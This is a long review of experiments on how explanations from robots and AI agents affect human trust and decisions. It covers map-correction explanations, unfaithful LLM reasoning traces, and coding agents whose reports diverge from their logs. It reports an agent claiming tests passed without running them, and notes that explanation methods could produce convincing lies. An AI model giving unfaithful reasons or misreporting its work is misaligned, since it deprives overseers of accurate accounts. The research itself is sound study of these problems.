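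A 2016 experiment by Stowers and colleagues gave people a choice between two plans, much like Mercado's. Even the least detailed display showed the agent's reasoning, including how much weight it gave to time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. The next display added the expected success of each plan, and the last added uncertainty and the assumption the agent had made to deal with it. Bhaskara reports that people accepted good plans most often with the last display but rated it the least usable. Stowers and colleagues published no significance tests for these results, so they are only weak evidence. Because no group saw the proposal alone, the experiment also cannot show whether the reasoning was worth including.

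Forecasts may even lead people to make worse choices. In a 2015 experiment by Wright and colleagues that Bhaskara describes, participants chose routes for soldiers and a robot. People who saw the reasoning with a forecast of total resource use used more fuel than people who saw the reasoning without it, though battery use did not differ. Here too, the lowest level of explanation included more than the routes, because their colours showed how much energy or time each stretch would take.

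*Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that adding information about uncertainty did not raise trust further. In Mercado's experiment, trust was higher than at the lowest transparency level only when this information was added. The results may differ partly because the studies labeled their levels differently. Mercado's highest level had no separate forecast of how the plan would turn out, so its statements of uncertainty were the only information participants received about the future.

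### Reasons that people could check on the map

*Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016) studied complacency, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader suggested detours. They also watched for threats and answered messages from a commander, who told them whether there was activity in the area. Wright randomly assigned each participant to one of three kinds of message.

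The shortest kind was just "Change to convoy path recommended", the closest any study here comes to a bare proposal. The second added a reason, such as dense fog in the area. The third also included how many hours ago the agent had received that report.

In the first experiment, the map showed hazards on the convoy's current route but nothing about the detour. People who received the reason accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations than people who received only the proposal. Adding the age of the report cancelled this benefit. Bhaskara also reports that the reason did not change how many good recommendations people rejected, and only marginally increased correct decisions overall.

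The accurate detail may have done harm because, in Wright's view, the age of the report is ambiguous. A participant who reads that the fog report is an hour old still does not know whether the fog has cleared, and the experiment offered no rule for deciding. The 2014 report by Chen and colleagues had recommended showing operators such limitations, for example that an old weather report might make some plans outdated. That example states the consequence, but participants reading RoboLeader's messages had to work it out themselves while also looking for threats.

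A designer who relied on the ratings would have made the wrong choice. The group that received the reason without the time accepted the fewest wrong recommendations, yet it rated the system less usable than the other two groups did. It also reported less trust than the group that received the time.

In the second experiment, the map showed hazards on both routes. Participants rejected more recommendations than in the first experiment, whichever message they received, and giving the reason had little effect on complacency. Including the age of the report again seemed to encourage complacency, since people decided faster and performed worse. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* that when people have plenty of information about their surroundings, individual differences may matter more than access to the agent's reasoning.

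Comparing two separate experiments gives weaker evidence than comparing groups within one, but there is a plausible explanation for the difference. The agent's reason supplied missing information when the map showed only one route, whereas people could check the advice themselves when it showed both. Wright found that for people who received the reason alone, the extra information on the map made no difference to complacency or trust. Two experiments can therefore use the same proposal-only message and get different results because of what else is on the screen. Experimenters should describe the whole screen when they report how much explanation a group received.

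### An in-car assistant that reports its steps

Designers of LLM agents also have to decide when to explain, because an agent can work for a minute or more before it finishes. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) describes how existing products differ. The programming tool Cursor is nearly silent while it works, whereas the agent Manus narrates every step. The search assistant Perplexity previews its steps but doesn't show intermediate results.

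To compare these approaches, the team seated 45 people from a car company in a car mock-up with a voice assistant. In one request, the assistant had to find a contact's address in an email, navigate there and add a charging stop if the battery would fall below 10%. One version clicked, displayed "I am planning..." and then stayed silent until its final answer. The other announced its planned steps and intermediate results every five seconds. Each participant used both versions, for a short and a long request, with and without a simulated driving task.

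The researchers scripted every word and its timing. They also started the silent version's longer final answer two seconds earlier, so both versions finished after exactly 26 seconds for the short request and 45 for the long one. Differences in total waiting time therefore cannot explain the results.

Participants nevertheless thought the version with updates was faster. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated its speed 5.19 for the short request and 4.97 for the long one, compared with 4.10 and 3.62 for the silent version. The effect on trust was small (d_z = 0.38, P = 0.042), where d_z is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The 95% confidence interval for the increase was 0.01 to 0.60 points on a seven-point scale. Kirmayr and colleagues had expected updates to increase workload, but participants reported slightly less, mostly because they were less frustrated.

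In its final answer to the long request, the silent version explained that it was adding a charging stop because the battery would drop below 10%, so it was not a proposal-only condition. Participants received that reason in both versions, and the experiment mainly varied when they heard it. They also had no plan to approve, because the assistant started the navigation itself. The scripted assistant carried out the requests successfully, so the rise in trust doesn't show whether people would have noticed a mistake.

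The updates also showed that the assistant was still working. Kirmayr and colleagues considered a third version with only simple signals such as "working on it", but left it out because earlier research had shown that such signals make waiting feel shorter. They suggest that updates with content work better than progress signals. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because nobody heard the signals alone and one of the scripted updates was just "Okay, one moment."

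In interviews afterwards, participants said they would want less detail once the assistant had proved reliable, but more for ambiguous or risky requests such as sending emails. A fixed amount of explanation may therefore suit neither new nor experienced users. A one-hour experiment cannot show how these preferences would develop.

### What reviews and newer experiments add

Reviewers disagree about whether transparency improves performance overall. Van de Merwe and colleagues, in the systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found indications that people perform better when a system presents proposals and gives reasons for them. They expect well-designed displays to achieve this without adding mental workload. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* reports that a pooled analysis of ten studies could not establish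 that transparency improves task performance on average.

The pooled result is hard to interpret because "more transparency" can mean adding different information in different experiments. Mercado first added reasons to a plan, while Stowers and colleagues started with reasons and added forecasts. If reasons help and forecasts add little, the average effect depends mainly on how many comparisons of each kind the analysis includes. Separate estimates for reasons and forecasts would be more useful to a designer, if there were enough experiments to pool.

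Newer experiments with unmanned vehicles are more favourable to transparency than the pooled result. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), higher transparency led to more accurate use of the advice, faster correct decisions, lower workload and more trust. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compared medium with high transparency, so it too lacked a proposal-only group. It had 193 participants, judging by its statistics. Those with high transparency took an average of 13.5 seconds to reach a correct decision, a quarter less than the 18.0 seconds with medium transparency, so more information on the screen evidently need not slow people down. High transparency did not increase trust, which depended instead on how reliable the advice was, as calibrated trust should.

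Confidence labels alone have done less well. The 2024 experiment also labeled advice as "somewhat" or "highly" confident, which did not make people's decisions more accurate. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) reports the same result when each piece of advice came with a valid measure of confidence. Explaining simple features of the algorithm once, in the instructions, helped substantially.

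Mercado's statements of uncertainty, by contrast, did help people reject bad plans. This may be because they named what was uncertain, such as the effect of fog on speed, so participants could check it against the messages about the mission, which they couldn't do with a label like "somewhat confident". This explanation is only a guess because the tasks differed in many other ways, but a study could easily test it by giving one group the label and another the named source of doubt.

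### Controls for length and reading time

In most of these experiments, each level showed everything in the level below it and something more. This resembles the choice a designer faces, but it makes the causes of an effect hard to separate. In the flooded-building example, the text grows from 8 to 77 words. At four words a second, a person would need about 2 seconds to read the shortest version and 19 to read the longest. The extra reading time alone could change people's decisions.

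Control texts of the same length, such as the panel proposed for the scout experiment, can be of two kinds, each useful for answering a different question. All three texts in this table have 26 words and come after the same proposal to take the west corridor.

| Kind of text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Real reason | "The west corridor is 40 metres shorter than the east corridor, and its doors are open. It leaves four rooms unsearched, but speed currently has priority." |
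| Neutral description | "The west corridor begins at the lobby and runs past the lifts, and its walls are white. It has four windows, and its floor is tiled." |
| Empty explanation | "The west corridor is the best route because it rated highest among the available routes. The planner weighed the relevant factors and then chose this one." |

The neutral description offers no justification for the route. The empty explanation is worded like one, with a "because" and a mention of careful weighing, but it adds nothing that the proposal did not already imply. Any system could attach it to any route, good or bad.

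Adding a fourth group that sees only the proposal lets the experimenter separate several effects. Any difference in results between this group and the one given the description comes from the extra text. If people accept more routes with the empty explanation than with the description, the mere appearance of a reason has persuaded them. If they make better decisions with the real reason than with the empty one, they have used the information in it. Comparing only the real reason with the bare proposal would mix these effects together.

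Equal word counts do not guarantee equal reading times, since people may skim a sentence about white walls and study one about unsearched rooms. The experimenter can record how long each text stays on the screen or fix the time for everyone, much as Kirmayr and colleagues matched the end of both versions. However, fixing the time hides any time that a good explanation would save.

Control texts can also make people do worse. Wright's participants became more complacent when they received an extra detail they could not interpret, and a pointless description might distract people in the same way. An empty explanation might annoy them once they notice that it never changes. The real explanation would then look better than it is by comparison. The experiment should therefore keep the proposal-only group even when it has a length-matched control. A small pilot study can also test whether people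 find the empty explanation as natural as the real one.

To find out which kind of information helps, an experimenter can include or omit reasons, forecasts and uncertainty independently, instead of adding them cumulatively. This gives eight possible displays. Uncertainty can be shown without a forecast because it can concern the system's information, such as an old water reading. A neutral description of the same length can replace each omitted element, so that all eight displays are equally long.

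Using eight displays instead of four need not require more participants. With 240 participants and four cumulative displays, each display has 60 people, and the effect of each step comes from comparing 60 people with 60. With eight displays, each has only 30 people, but half of all participants see reasons and half do not, so the average effect of reasons comes from comparing 120 people with 120. The same holds for forecasts and for uncertainty. The eight-display design would also include the combination that Chen and colleagues proposed for people in a hurry, a plan with its expected outcome and no reasoning. Its weakness is that comparisons between individual displays, such as forecasts with and without reasons, involve only 30 people per group.

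## Deciding what the explanation says and checking that it is true

Two explanations of equal length can give a person different information about the same route. A robot might report that the corridor ahead is clear, or that the obvious alternative would take seven minutes longer. Automated planning methods can compute both kinds of explanation from the model behind the plan. LLM agents write their explanations without computing them from such a model, which makes it harder to know whether the explanations are true.

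### Correcting the person's map

Suppose the robot in the flooded building has to get from the lobby to the far stairwell and proposes taking the south corridor. The person outside has this morning's map, but the robot has updated its own copy on the way (the details are invented).

| Corridor | Person's map | Robot's map |
|---|---|---|
| North | Clear: 2 minutes | Rubble that takes 10 minutes to remove: 12 minutes in all |
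| Middle | Locked fire door: no way through (3 minutes if it were open) | Door open, but water slows the robot: 9 minutes |
| South | Fallen cabinet: no way through | Cabinet gone: 5 minutes |

The robot has also detected that the ceiling has collapsed in the archive, which is on none of these routes. The maps therefore differ in five facts: the rubble, the open door, the water, the missing cabinet and the archive ceiling.

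The person thinks that the south corridor is impassable and the north corridor ideal. Model reconciliation removes this disagreement by correcting the person's model of the task until the proposed plan looks optimal in it. In the definition that Sreedharan and colleagues use, R is the robot's model and H is what the person believes that model to be. Let C(π, M) stand for the cost of plan π in model M, here the time it takes, and B(M) for the cost of the best valid plan in that model. The robot's plan is optimal in its own model, so C(π, R) = B(R). A complete explanation is a set E of corrections to H, each of which brings H closer to R, such that

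C(π, H + E) = B(H + E)

Several sets of corrections can meet this condition, and some useful explanations do not meet it. The main variants differ in how much they include.

| Variant | What the robot reports | How the south corridor then looks to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | The cabinet is gone. | Possible, but 3 minutes slower than the north corridor |
| Minimally complete | The cabinet is gone, and there is rubble in the north corridor. | The best route |
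| Minimally monotonic | The cabinet is gone, there is rubble in the north corridor, and there is water in the middle one. | The best route, whichever other differences the person discovers later |
| Model patch | All five differences | The best route |

A plan patch covers only the actions in the plan, so it can show that the plan would work but not always that it is the best. A model patch is complete but includes irrelevant facts such as the archive ceiling. The minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of facts that satisfies the equation, but it no longer justifies the plan if the person later hears that the fire door is open. Their map doesn't show the water, so they would think the middle corridor takes 3 minutes and again see the south corridor as a mistake. The minimally monotonic explanation prevents this by including the water. This matters in experiments where each participant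 sees several plans in the same building, because an explanation of one plan can undermine an earlier explanation.

To find the minimally complete explanation, a program starts from the person's map and tries single corrections, then pairs, then larger combinations. It recalculates the best plan after each attempt and stops when that plan is no better than the robot's. The search can involve up to 32 combinations for five differences and more than a million for 20, so Sreedharan and colleagues also describe faster approximations, which don't guarantee that the robot's plan will look optimal.

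The method assumes that the robot has an accurate copy of the person's map and that the person will draw the right conclusion from the corrections. Every correction has to agree with the robot's own model, so the corrections are true if that model is accurate. Without that rule, the same search could return the shortest convincing lie. Sreedharan and colleagues discuss how AI systems could use these techniques to deceive people.

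### Testing map corrections on people

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) reports two studies with a mock search-and-rescue task. In one, 22 students took the robot's place and explained 12 plans by marking corrections on a teammate's map. Twelve students only had to show that each plan was correct and optimal, and they mostly marked every difference from the robot's map. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations. The students were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some added notes comparing the plan's cost with an alternative's.

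In the other study, 27 people played the role of the commander. On each of 12 maps, they judged whether a given route was the best possible or only workable. They gained 50 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They could also skip a map without penalty or use 5 points to get an explanation, whose type the software chose at random. Participants who got an explanation usually judged the route correctly, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

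No group went without explanations, so the study cannot show how many routes people would have judged correctly from the map alone. The scoring also makes it hard to tell whether participants understood the explanations or simply believed them. After a minimally complete explanation or a model patch, the right answer was always "best possible", so a participant who believed every such explanation would have made no mistakes. The plan patches are a better test, because on some maps they established only that the route would work. Participants usually gave the right answer there too, which suggests that they thought through the corrections.

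A robot can avoid explaining by choosing the route the person expects. In the flooded building, it would clear the rubble in the north corridor and arrive after 12 minutes instead of 5. Chakraborti and colleagues measured this trade-off on their maps. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, while compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one. Plans that already looked optimal to the person had a cost of 16 and needed none, yet participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. They may have found it hard to confirm that a route was the shortest even when their map was sufficient.

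### Comparing the plan with an alternative

People often have a particular alternative in mind when they ask about a plan. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions about them. All but 11 were "why" questions, and about 90% of the total asked why the plan did one thing rather than another. The most common kind, with 75 questions, asked why an action was in the plan.

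A contrastive explanation answers such a question by making the planner follow the alternative and comparing the result with the original plan. The program translates the question into a constraint φ and adds it to the planning model Π. If the person asks "Why not the north corridor?", φ requires the robot to use that corridor. The restricted model, Π × φ, allows only plans that solve the original task and satisfy φ. The planner solves the restricted problem, and the display shows both plans.

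| Proposed plan | Plan through the north corridor |
|---|---|
| Drive through the south corridor: 5 minutes | Remove the rubble: 10 minutes |
| | Drive through the north corridor: 2 minutes |
| Total: 5 minutes | Total: 12 minutes |

The person learns about the rubble even though the robot had no information about what was on their map. But the person has to ask the right questions. Someone who asks only about the north corridor won't learn about the water in the middle one.

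A comparison can also show that the plan is worse than the alternative, because planners often find a good solution to a hard problem but not the best one. Krarup and colleagues tested their method with 840 randomly generated questions. In one problem about moving and stacking crates, the forced alternative took a third less time than the original plan. Contrastive explanations are therefore attractive for experiments on calibrated trust, since they can make a bad plan look worse. However, the planner found no solution within the time limit for 86 of the questions, and a person could easily mistake this for proof that no alternative exists.

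Krarup and colleagues then randomly divided 20 volunteers into two groups of ten, who questioned a plan for warehouse robots. Both groups saw the alternative plan next to the original. For one group, the display also highlighted the differences and the costs. That group's median answer on a five-point satisfaction scale was 4, compared with 3 in the other group. The reported P value of about 0.0000001 overstates the evidence because the test seems to have treated roughly 160 answers from 20 people as independent, although one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The alternative plan is itself an explanation, and the group without highlighting or costs saw it too, so the study tested those additions rather than the effect of explaining. It did not test whether participants understood the plan better.

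*Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) included a condition without explanations. Each of 100 online participants rated seven displays for routes on three grid maps. Adding "because it leads to the shortest route" to a single move raised ratings of both understanding and trust. A reason about keeping future routes flexible raised understanding but had almost no effect on trust. Ratings were low when there was no explanation, but this result means little because participants were rating how well they understood the explanation's information and whether they trusted it to be correct, which they could hardly do without an explanation. Testing what participants knew about the route would have allowed a fairer comparison.

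### True reasons and faithful reasons

A planner that computes a minimally complete explanation checks that each reported fact is in the robot's model and that, without that fact, the plan would not look optimal to the person. The explanation can still be wrong about the building. For example, if a rescue team has removed the rubble since the robot passed, the robot will still report it.

A different fault is possible when an LLM agent writes the explanation. Suppose the agent proposes the south corridor because the user happened to mention it earlier, then writes that it chose this route because of the rubble in the north corridor. The rubble is there, but the explanation is not faithful because it misdescribes what produced the plan. The agent might propose the south corridor just as readily when the north corridor is clear, so a person who accepted the stated reason would learn the wrong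 lesson about when to rely on the agent.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reasoning trace, the text an LLM produces while working towards an answer, can be faithful to what went on inside the model and still contain bad reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) separates whether an answer is correct from whether the trace is a valid derivation of it. An experimenter therefore has to check an explanation's facts, logic and faithfulness separately. Participants can sometimes check the facts and logic themselves, but they have almost no way to check the faithfulness.

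There is good evidence that traces are often unfaithful. In a common test, researchers put a hint about the answer in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. According to the review in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), models frequently use the hint without saying so, although traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the written reasoning to solve the problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than others, but it used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions.

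Traces can also mislead readers about when a model settled on an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined nine models on seven benchmarks and found that they often settled on an answer before stating it, and in between produced text that looked like deliberation. The models were fairly small and had published weights, so the rates may not apply to the larger models behind current agents. The results give experimenters a reason to test their particular system instead of assuming that its trace is either accurate or worthless.

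*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives two conditions for such a test. The trace should be sufficient, meaning that the prompt provides no further information about the answer once the trace is known. It should also be necessary, meaning that the model reaches its answer through the trace, without a shortcut from the prompt. A trace can meet the first condition and fail the second. If the agent chose the south corridor because of the user's earlier message, but its trace gave an argument about rubble, a reader could still predict the choice from the trace.

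To test necessity, the experimenter can replace "there is rubble in the north corridor" in the trace with "the north corridor is clear" and let the agent continue. If it now chooses the north corridor, the sentence probably mattered. If it still chooses the south corridor, it may have ignored the sentence or noticed the error. Work cited in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that models sometimes silently correct errors in their reasoning. The experimenter can avoid this ambiguity by removing the rubble from the agent's map and starting again. If the agent still proposes the south corridor, with a new justification, the rubble was probably not the reason for its original choice.

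Asking the agent afterwards what influenced it is a weaker check because the answer is only more generated text. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* found that models can fail to acknowledge reasoning that affected their output.

### What readers notice in flawed reasoning

False explanations would do less harm if readers caught them. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether 800 online participants would catch errors in AI reasoning. Each participant judged only one case, which consisted of an image with a short description of a social situation, an AI model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. The researchers started with reasoning that had no known errors and altered some of it by leaving out an important step, introducing a contradiction, or adding an invented detail.

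| Reasoning shown | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Almost one in six people in the group with sound reasoning reported an error that was not there, so the other groups need to be compared with this one. Compared with that group, reports of errors were 54 percentage points higher for contradictions and 51 points higher for invented details, but only 24 points higher for missing steps. Missing steps are harder to spot because the text contains nothing for a reader to point to, as it does with a contradiction or an invented object.

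Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who reported an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who missed it gave 3.12, about the same as people who saw reasoning without flaws. Park and colleagues did not control who noticed the errors, so this difference does not prove that missing an error raises trust. People who already trusted the model, or agreed with its verdict, may have read less carefully. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more reliable. Average trust was lower in the groups that saw flawed reasoning, though the drop was smallest when the flaw was missing steps.

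Tone had a different effect. Participants reported errors in 47.0% of cases when the wording was neutral and in 40.5% when it included phrases such as "without doubt". Trust was 2.70 in both groups, so measuring trust alone would not have revealed this difference.

All the groups saw some reasoning, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have trusted the verdicts more or less without it. Park and colleagues also asked every participant about errors before asking about trust, which probably made the participants more suspicious than ordinary users. Moral verdicts also have no agreed ground truth, and a participant could reasonably reject one for reasons unrelated to the flaw. Plans are often easier to check than moral verdicts, at least when the relevant facts are on the screen.

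Missing steps deserve particular attention in explanations of plans. For example, "The north corridor has rubble, so take the south corridor" leaves out the middle corridor. A minimally complete explanation also leaves out facts, but only ones the program has checked that the person does not need to see the plan as optimal. An LLM agent's explanation has no such guarantee. It could omit the one fact that would have changed the person's decision, even if it argues both for and against the plan.

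Other AI models cannot yet reliably replace human checking. Park and colleagues gave the same task to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. The models detected 70% to 94% of the contradictions but only 30% to 68% of the missing steps. A prompt that asked specifically about missing steps raised detection to 90%, but wrongly flagged half of the sound reasoning. An experimenter could use such a prompt to select explanations for a person to review, but not to certify them as complete.

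### Agents that depart from their plans

An agent's stated plan may be inaccurate. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used programming agents on their own projects. They compared the agents' stated plans, the software's logs of what the agents did, and the agents' final reports. In the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, the agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps.

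The figure is approximate. An LLM extracted the planned steps, and a manual check of a sample found that about a fifth were not in the text. The researchers also sorted all steps into just six types, such as reading and writing, so a plan to edit one file could count as matching an edit to another. Many of the plans were passing remarks about the next few steps, not proposals that a user had approved. Still, people who approve an agent's plan should not assume that it describes exactly what will happen.

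An agent can have good reason to depart from its plan. A robot that finds the south corridor blocked, for example, should turn back. In the programming sessions, how far an agent departed from its plan did not predict whether developers later had to modify its code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). But departures make an experiment harder to interpret, because participants judge one plan while the result comes from another. If the agent repairs a bad plan without saying so, a participant who rightly rejected the original plan will appear too cautious.

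The agent's final report will not reliably reveal that it departed from its plan. On average, reports covered only 9.4% of the logged actions. Much of this omission is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. More worryingly, the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (Spearman correlation 0.55). One agent reported that all tests had passed when, according to the log, it had only searched the test files without running them.

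### Checking plans and inserting false reasons

An experimenter who wants to study a real agent should therefore save its plan before it starts and compare that plan with the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich use the formula

divergence = 1 − LCS / number of planned steps

where LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both the plan and the log in the same order, with other steps allowed in between. Suppose the robot plans to enter the south corridor, photograph a storeroom, measure the water level and go to the stairwell. It actually enters the corridor, measures the water, moves a chair and goes to the stairwell. Three of the four planned steps appear in the right order, so the divergence is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. The agents in the programming sessions averaged 0.36.

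The formula ignores extra steps, so an agent that did everything it had planned and also deleted the user's files would score a perfect 0. The experimenter should count unplanned steps separately and look closely at any that are hard to undo. If divergence differs between the groups, the explanations may have changed how people directed the agent, or the agent may have behaved differently by chance. Replaying recorded sessions to every group, as in the proposed follow-up to the scout experiment, removes this uncertainty.

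The log cannot show whether participants pay attention to the reasons, but the experimenter can test this by inserting false explanations and seeing whether trust falls. The truth of the reason should vary independently of the quality of the route. Otherwise, a participant who rejects a bad route with a false reason may have noticed only that the route was bad. The four combinations could look like this in the flooded building, with camera pictures of each corridor on the screen.

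| | True reason | False reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good route | "Take the south corridor. There is rubble in the north corridor." | "Take the south corridor. There is a fire in the north corridor." |
| Bad route | "Take the north corridor. It is the shortest route." | "Take the north corridor. There is no rubble in it." |

A careful participant would accept both good routes and reject both bad ones, but would trust the explanations in the right-hand column less. The two good routes provide the clearest comparison because only the reason differs. If participants trust both explanations equally, they either did not check the false reason or did not care that it was false. The true reason for the bad route leaves out the rubble, so it also tests whether participants notice an omission.

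Participants must be able to detect the false explanations. Without the camera pictures, believing in the fire would not be careless, and a stable trust rating would not show whether someone was paying attention. The false reasons should match the true ones in length and tone, since confident wording alone can reduce how many errors people report. Most of the explanations should be true, because participants who see many false ones will start looking for errors in a way ordinary users would not. Asking whether anything was wrong can also make people suspicious, so it is better to ask about trust first or to randomize the order.

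## Choosing the task, the system's error rate and the moment of decision

To find out whether people accept good plans and reject bad ones, an experimenter has to let the system fail sometimes. How often it fails, when participants have to answer and whether they could have noticed the failure can change the result as much as the explanation does.

### Why the system has to fail

Let r be the share of a system's proposals that are good, a the share of good proposals that people accept, and b the share of bad ones that they accept, which measures overreliance. Then

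acceptance = ra + (1 − r)b

right decisions = ra + (1 − r)(1 − b)

If the system never fails, r is 1 and b disappears from both formulas, so accepting everything without looking earns a perfect score. (The scouts, which always reached the far corner, left a similar gap in the results on trust.)

The system's error rate also determines how helpful a merely persuasive explanation appears. Suppose, in an invented example, that adding a reason raises people's acceptance rate from 70% to 90% for good and bad proposals alike.

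| Share of proposals that are good | Right decisions without the reason | Right decisions with the reason |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 42% | 34% |

Nobody in this example has become better at telling good proposals from bad ones, but an experimenter who tested only the most reliable system would report that reasons improve decisions. Fok and Weld raise this doubt in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) about a group of earlier studies in which explanations improved people's decisions but the AI was much better at the task than they were.

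The system's error rate has to be the same with and without explanations. With an LLM agent, this means showing every group the same saved plans. To learn how the effect of explanations depends on reliability, the experimenter can test every kind of explanation at two error rates.

The best error rate depends partly on how well people do alone. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people to solve mazes with the help of a simulated AI. People working alone were right 83.5% of the time in pilot tests, so the team set the AI's accuracy at 80% so that neither was clearly the better one to rely on. The team also spread the AI's errors over mazes with short, medium and long solutions, so that participants could not learn to expect errors in one kind of maze.

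When a system is far better than its user, accepting everything it suggests can be sensible. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI in a rare case where it fails, this is overreliance under the usual definition. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the strategy, and call reliance appropriate whenever the AI can be expected to do better than the person. Very reliable systems also produce few failures to study. At an error rate of 5%, a session with 20 routes contains only one bad route.

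### A reconnaissance robot with a faulty camera

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, varied reliability and explanation separately. In an online simulation, participants searched a town with a robot in three missions of eight buildings each. The robot scanned each building first with a sensor for chemical and similar weapons, a camera and a microphone, then declared it safe or dangerous. The participant decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. Entering a dangerous building without gear was fatal and sent the team back to the start. Putting the gear on took about 30 seconds, and so did taking it off.

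One version of the robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so it sometimes called a dangerous building safe. Each version came with one of four displays: the verdict alone, the verdict with the readings of two sensors, the verdict with the readings of all three, or the verdict with the robot's confidence in that verdict. This made eight robots, and each participant worked with only one.

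A later analysis, *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023), explains that the sensor readings followed a script. Everyone who worked with the faulty robot therefore faced the same errors, whatever explanation they received. A companion article, *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), puts the robot's error rate at 16.7% (4 of 24 buildings). Gurney and colleagues give its accuracy as 80%, slightly below the 83.3% that this error rate implies.

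### Turning the robot's probabilities into sentences

The robot planned with a partially observable Markov decision problem (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when some facts are hidden. Wang and colleagues wrote sentence templates for each of the model's six parts.

| Part of the model | What it covers | Example of a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, A | What the robot can do, such as declare a building safe | "I think the doctor's office is safe." |
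| States, S | The possible facts, to which the robot assigns probabilities | "I am 67% confident about this assessment." |
| Transitions, P | How likely each outcome of an action is | "There is a 33% probability that you will be injured" |
| Observations, Ω | The possible sensor readings | "My sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals." |
| Observation function, O | How likely each reading is in each state | "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." |
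| Rewards, R | The value of safety, time and a completed search | "The protective gear will slow you down a little." |

After each reading ω, the robot updates the probability b(s) of every possible state s with the rule

new b(s) ∝ O(ω | s) × b(s)

The system multiplies each state's old probability by the probability of getting the observed reading in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It declares the building safe or dangerous, whichever verdict has the higher expected reward.

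An invented example shows why the robot's confidence can expose its mistakes. The robot starts with a 30% chance that a café contains gunmen. It assumes that its camera misses gunmen 10% of the time and never raises a false alarm, and that its microphone picks up hostile talk 80% of the time when gunmen are present and 10% of the time when they are not. But the camera is broken and shows an empty room, while the microphone picks up hostile talk. The weight for gunmen is then 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.024, and the weight for no gunmen is 0.7 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.07. The robot therefore puts the chance of gunmen at 0.024 / 0.094, or 26%. If it calls the café safe, it reports 74% confidence. If the microphone had picked up no hostile talk, the robot would have reported 99%.

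Participants can take the low confidence figure as a warning, but the figure is low only because the working microphone contradicts the broken camera. If the robot had only one sensor and wrongly treated it as reliable, it would report high confidence in a wrong verdict. Its explanation at least comes from the numbers that produced the verdict, and we can't assume the same when an LLM explains its plan.

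### Better decisions with the unreliable robot

With the faulty robot, two of the three explanations made a large difference. Wang and colleagues reported the figures in the first four rows of the table. The last two rows are estimates from the formulas above with r = 5/6, because right decisions minus acceptance equals (1 − r)(1 − 2b). An accuracy of 80% would change these estimates by less than four percentage points.

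| Faulty robot | Verdict only | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Advice followed | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Right decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| Good advice followed (estimate) | 78% | 81% | 91% | 96% |
| Bad advice followed (estimate) | 57% | 59% | 34% | 28% |

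When people saw the three sensor readings or the confidence figure, they followed more of the good advice and less of the bad, as they should if explanations inform them. The overall rate at which they followed advice doesn't show this, because the two changes partly cancel out.

The two-sensor display covered the weapon sensor and the camera. A participant who distrusted the camera still could not tell whether a building that looked empty was empty. The microphone reading gave people something to compare with the camera's, and the confidence figure combined the evidence for them. Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations help only if people can act on them.

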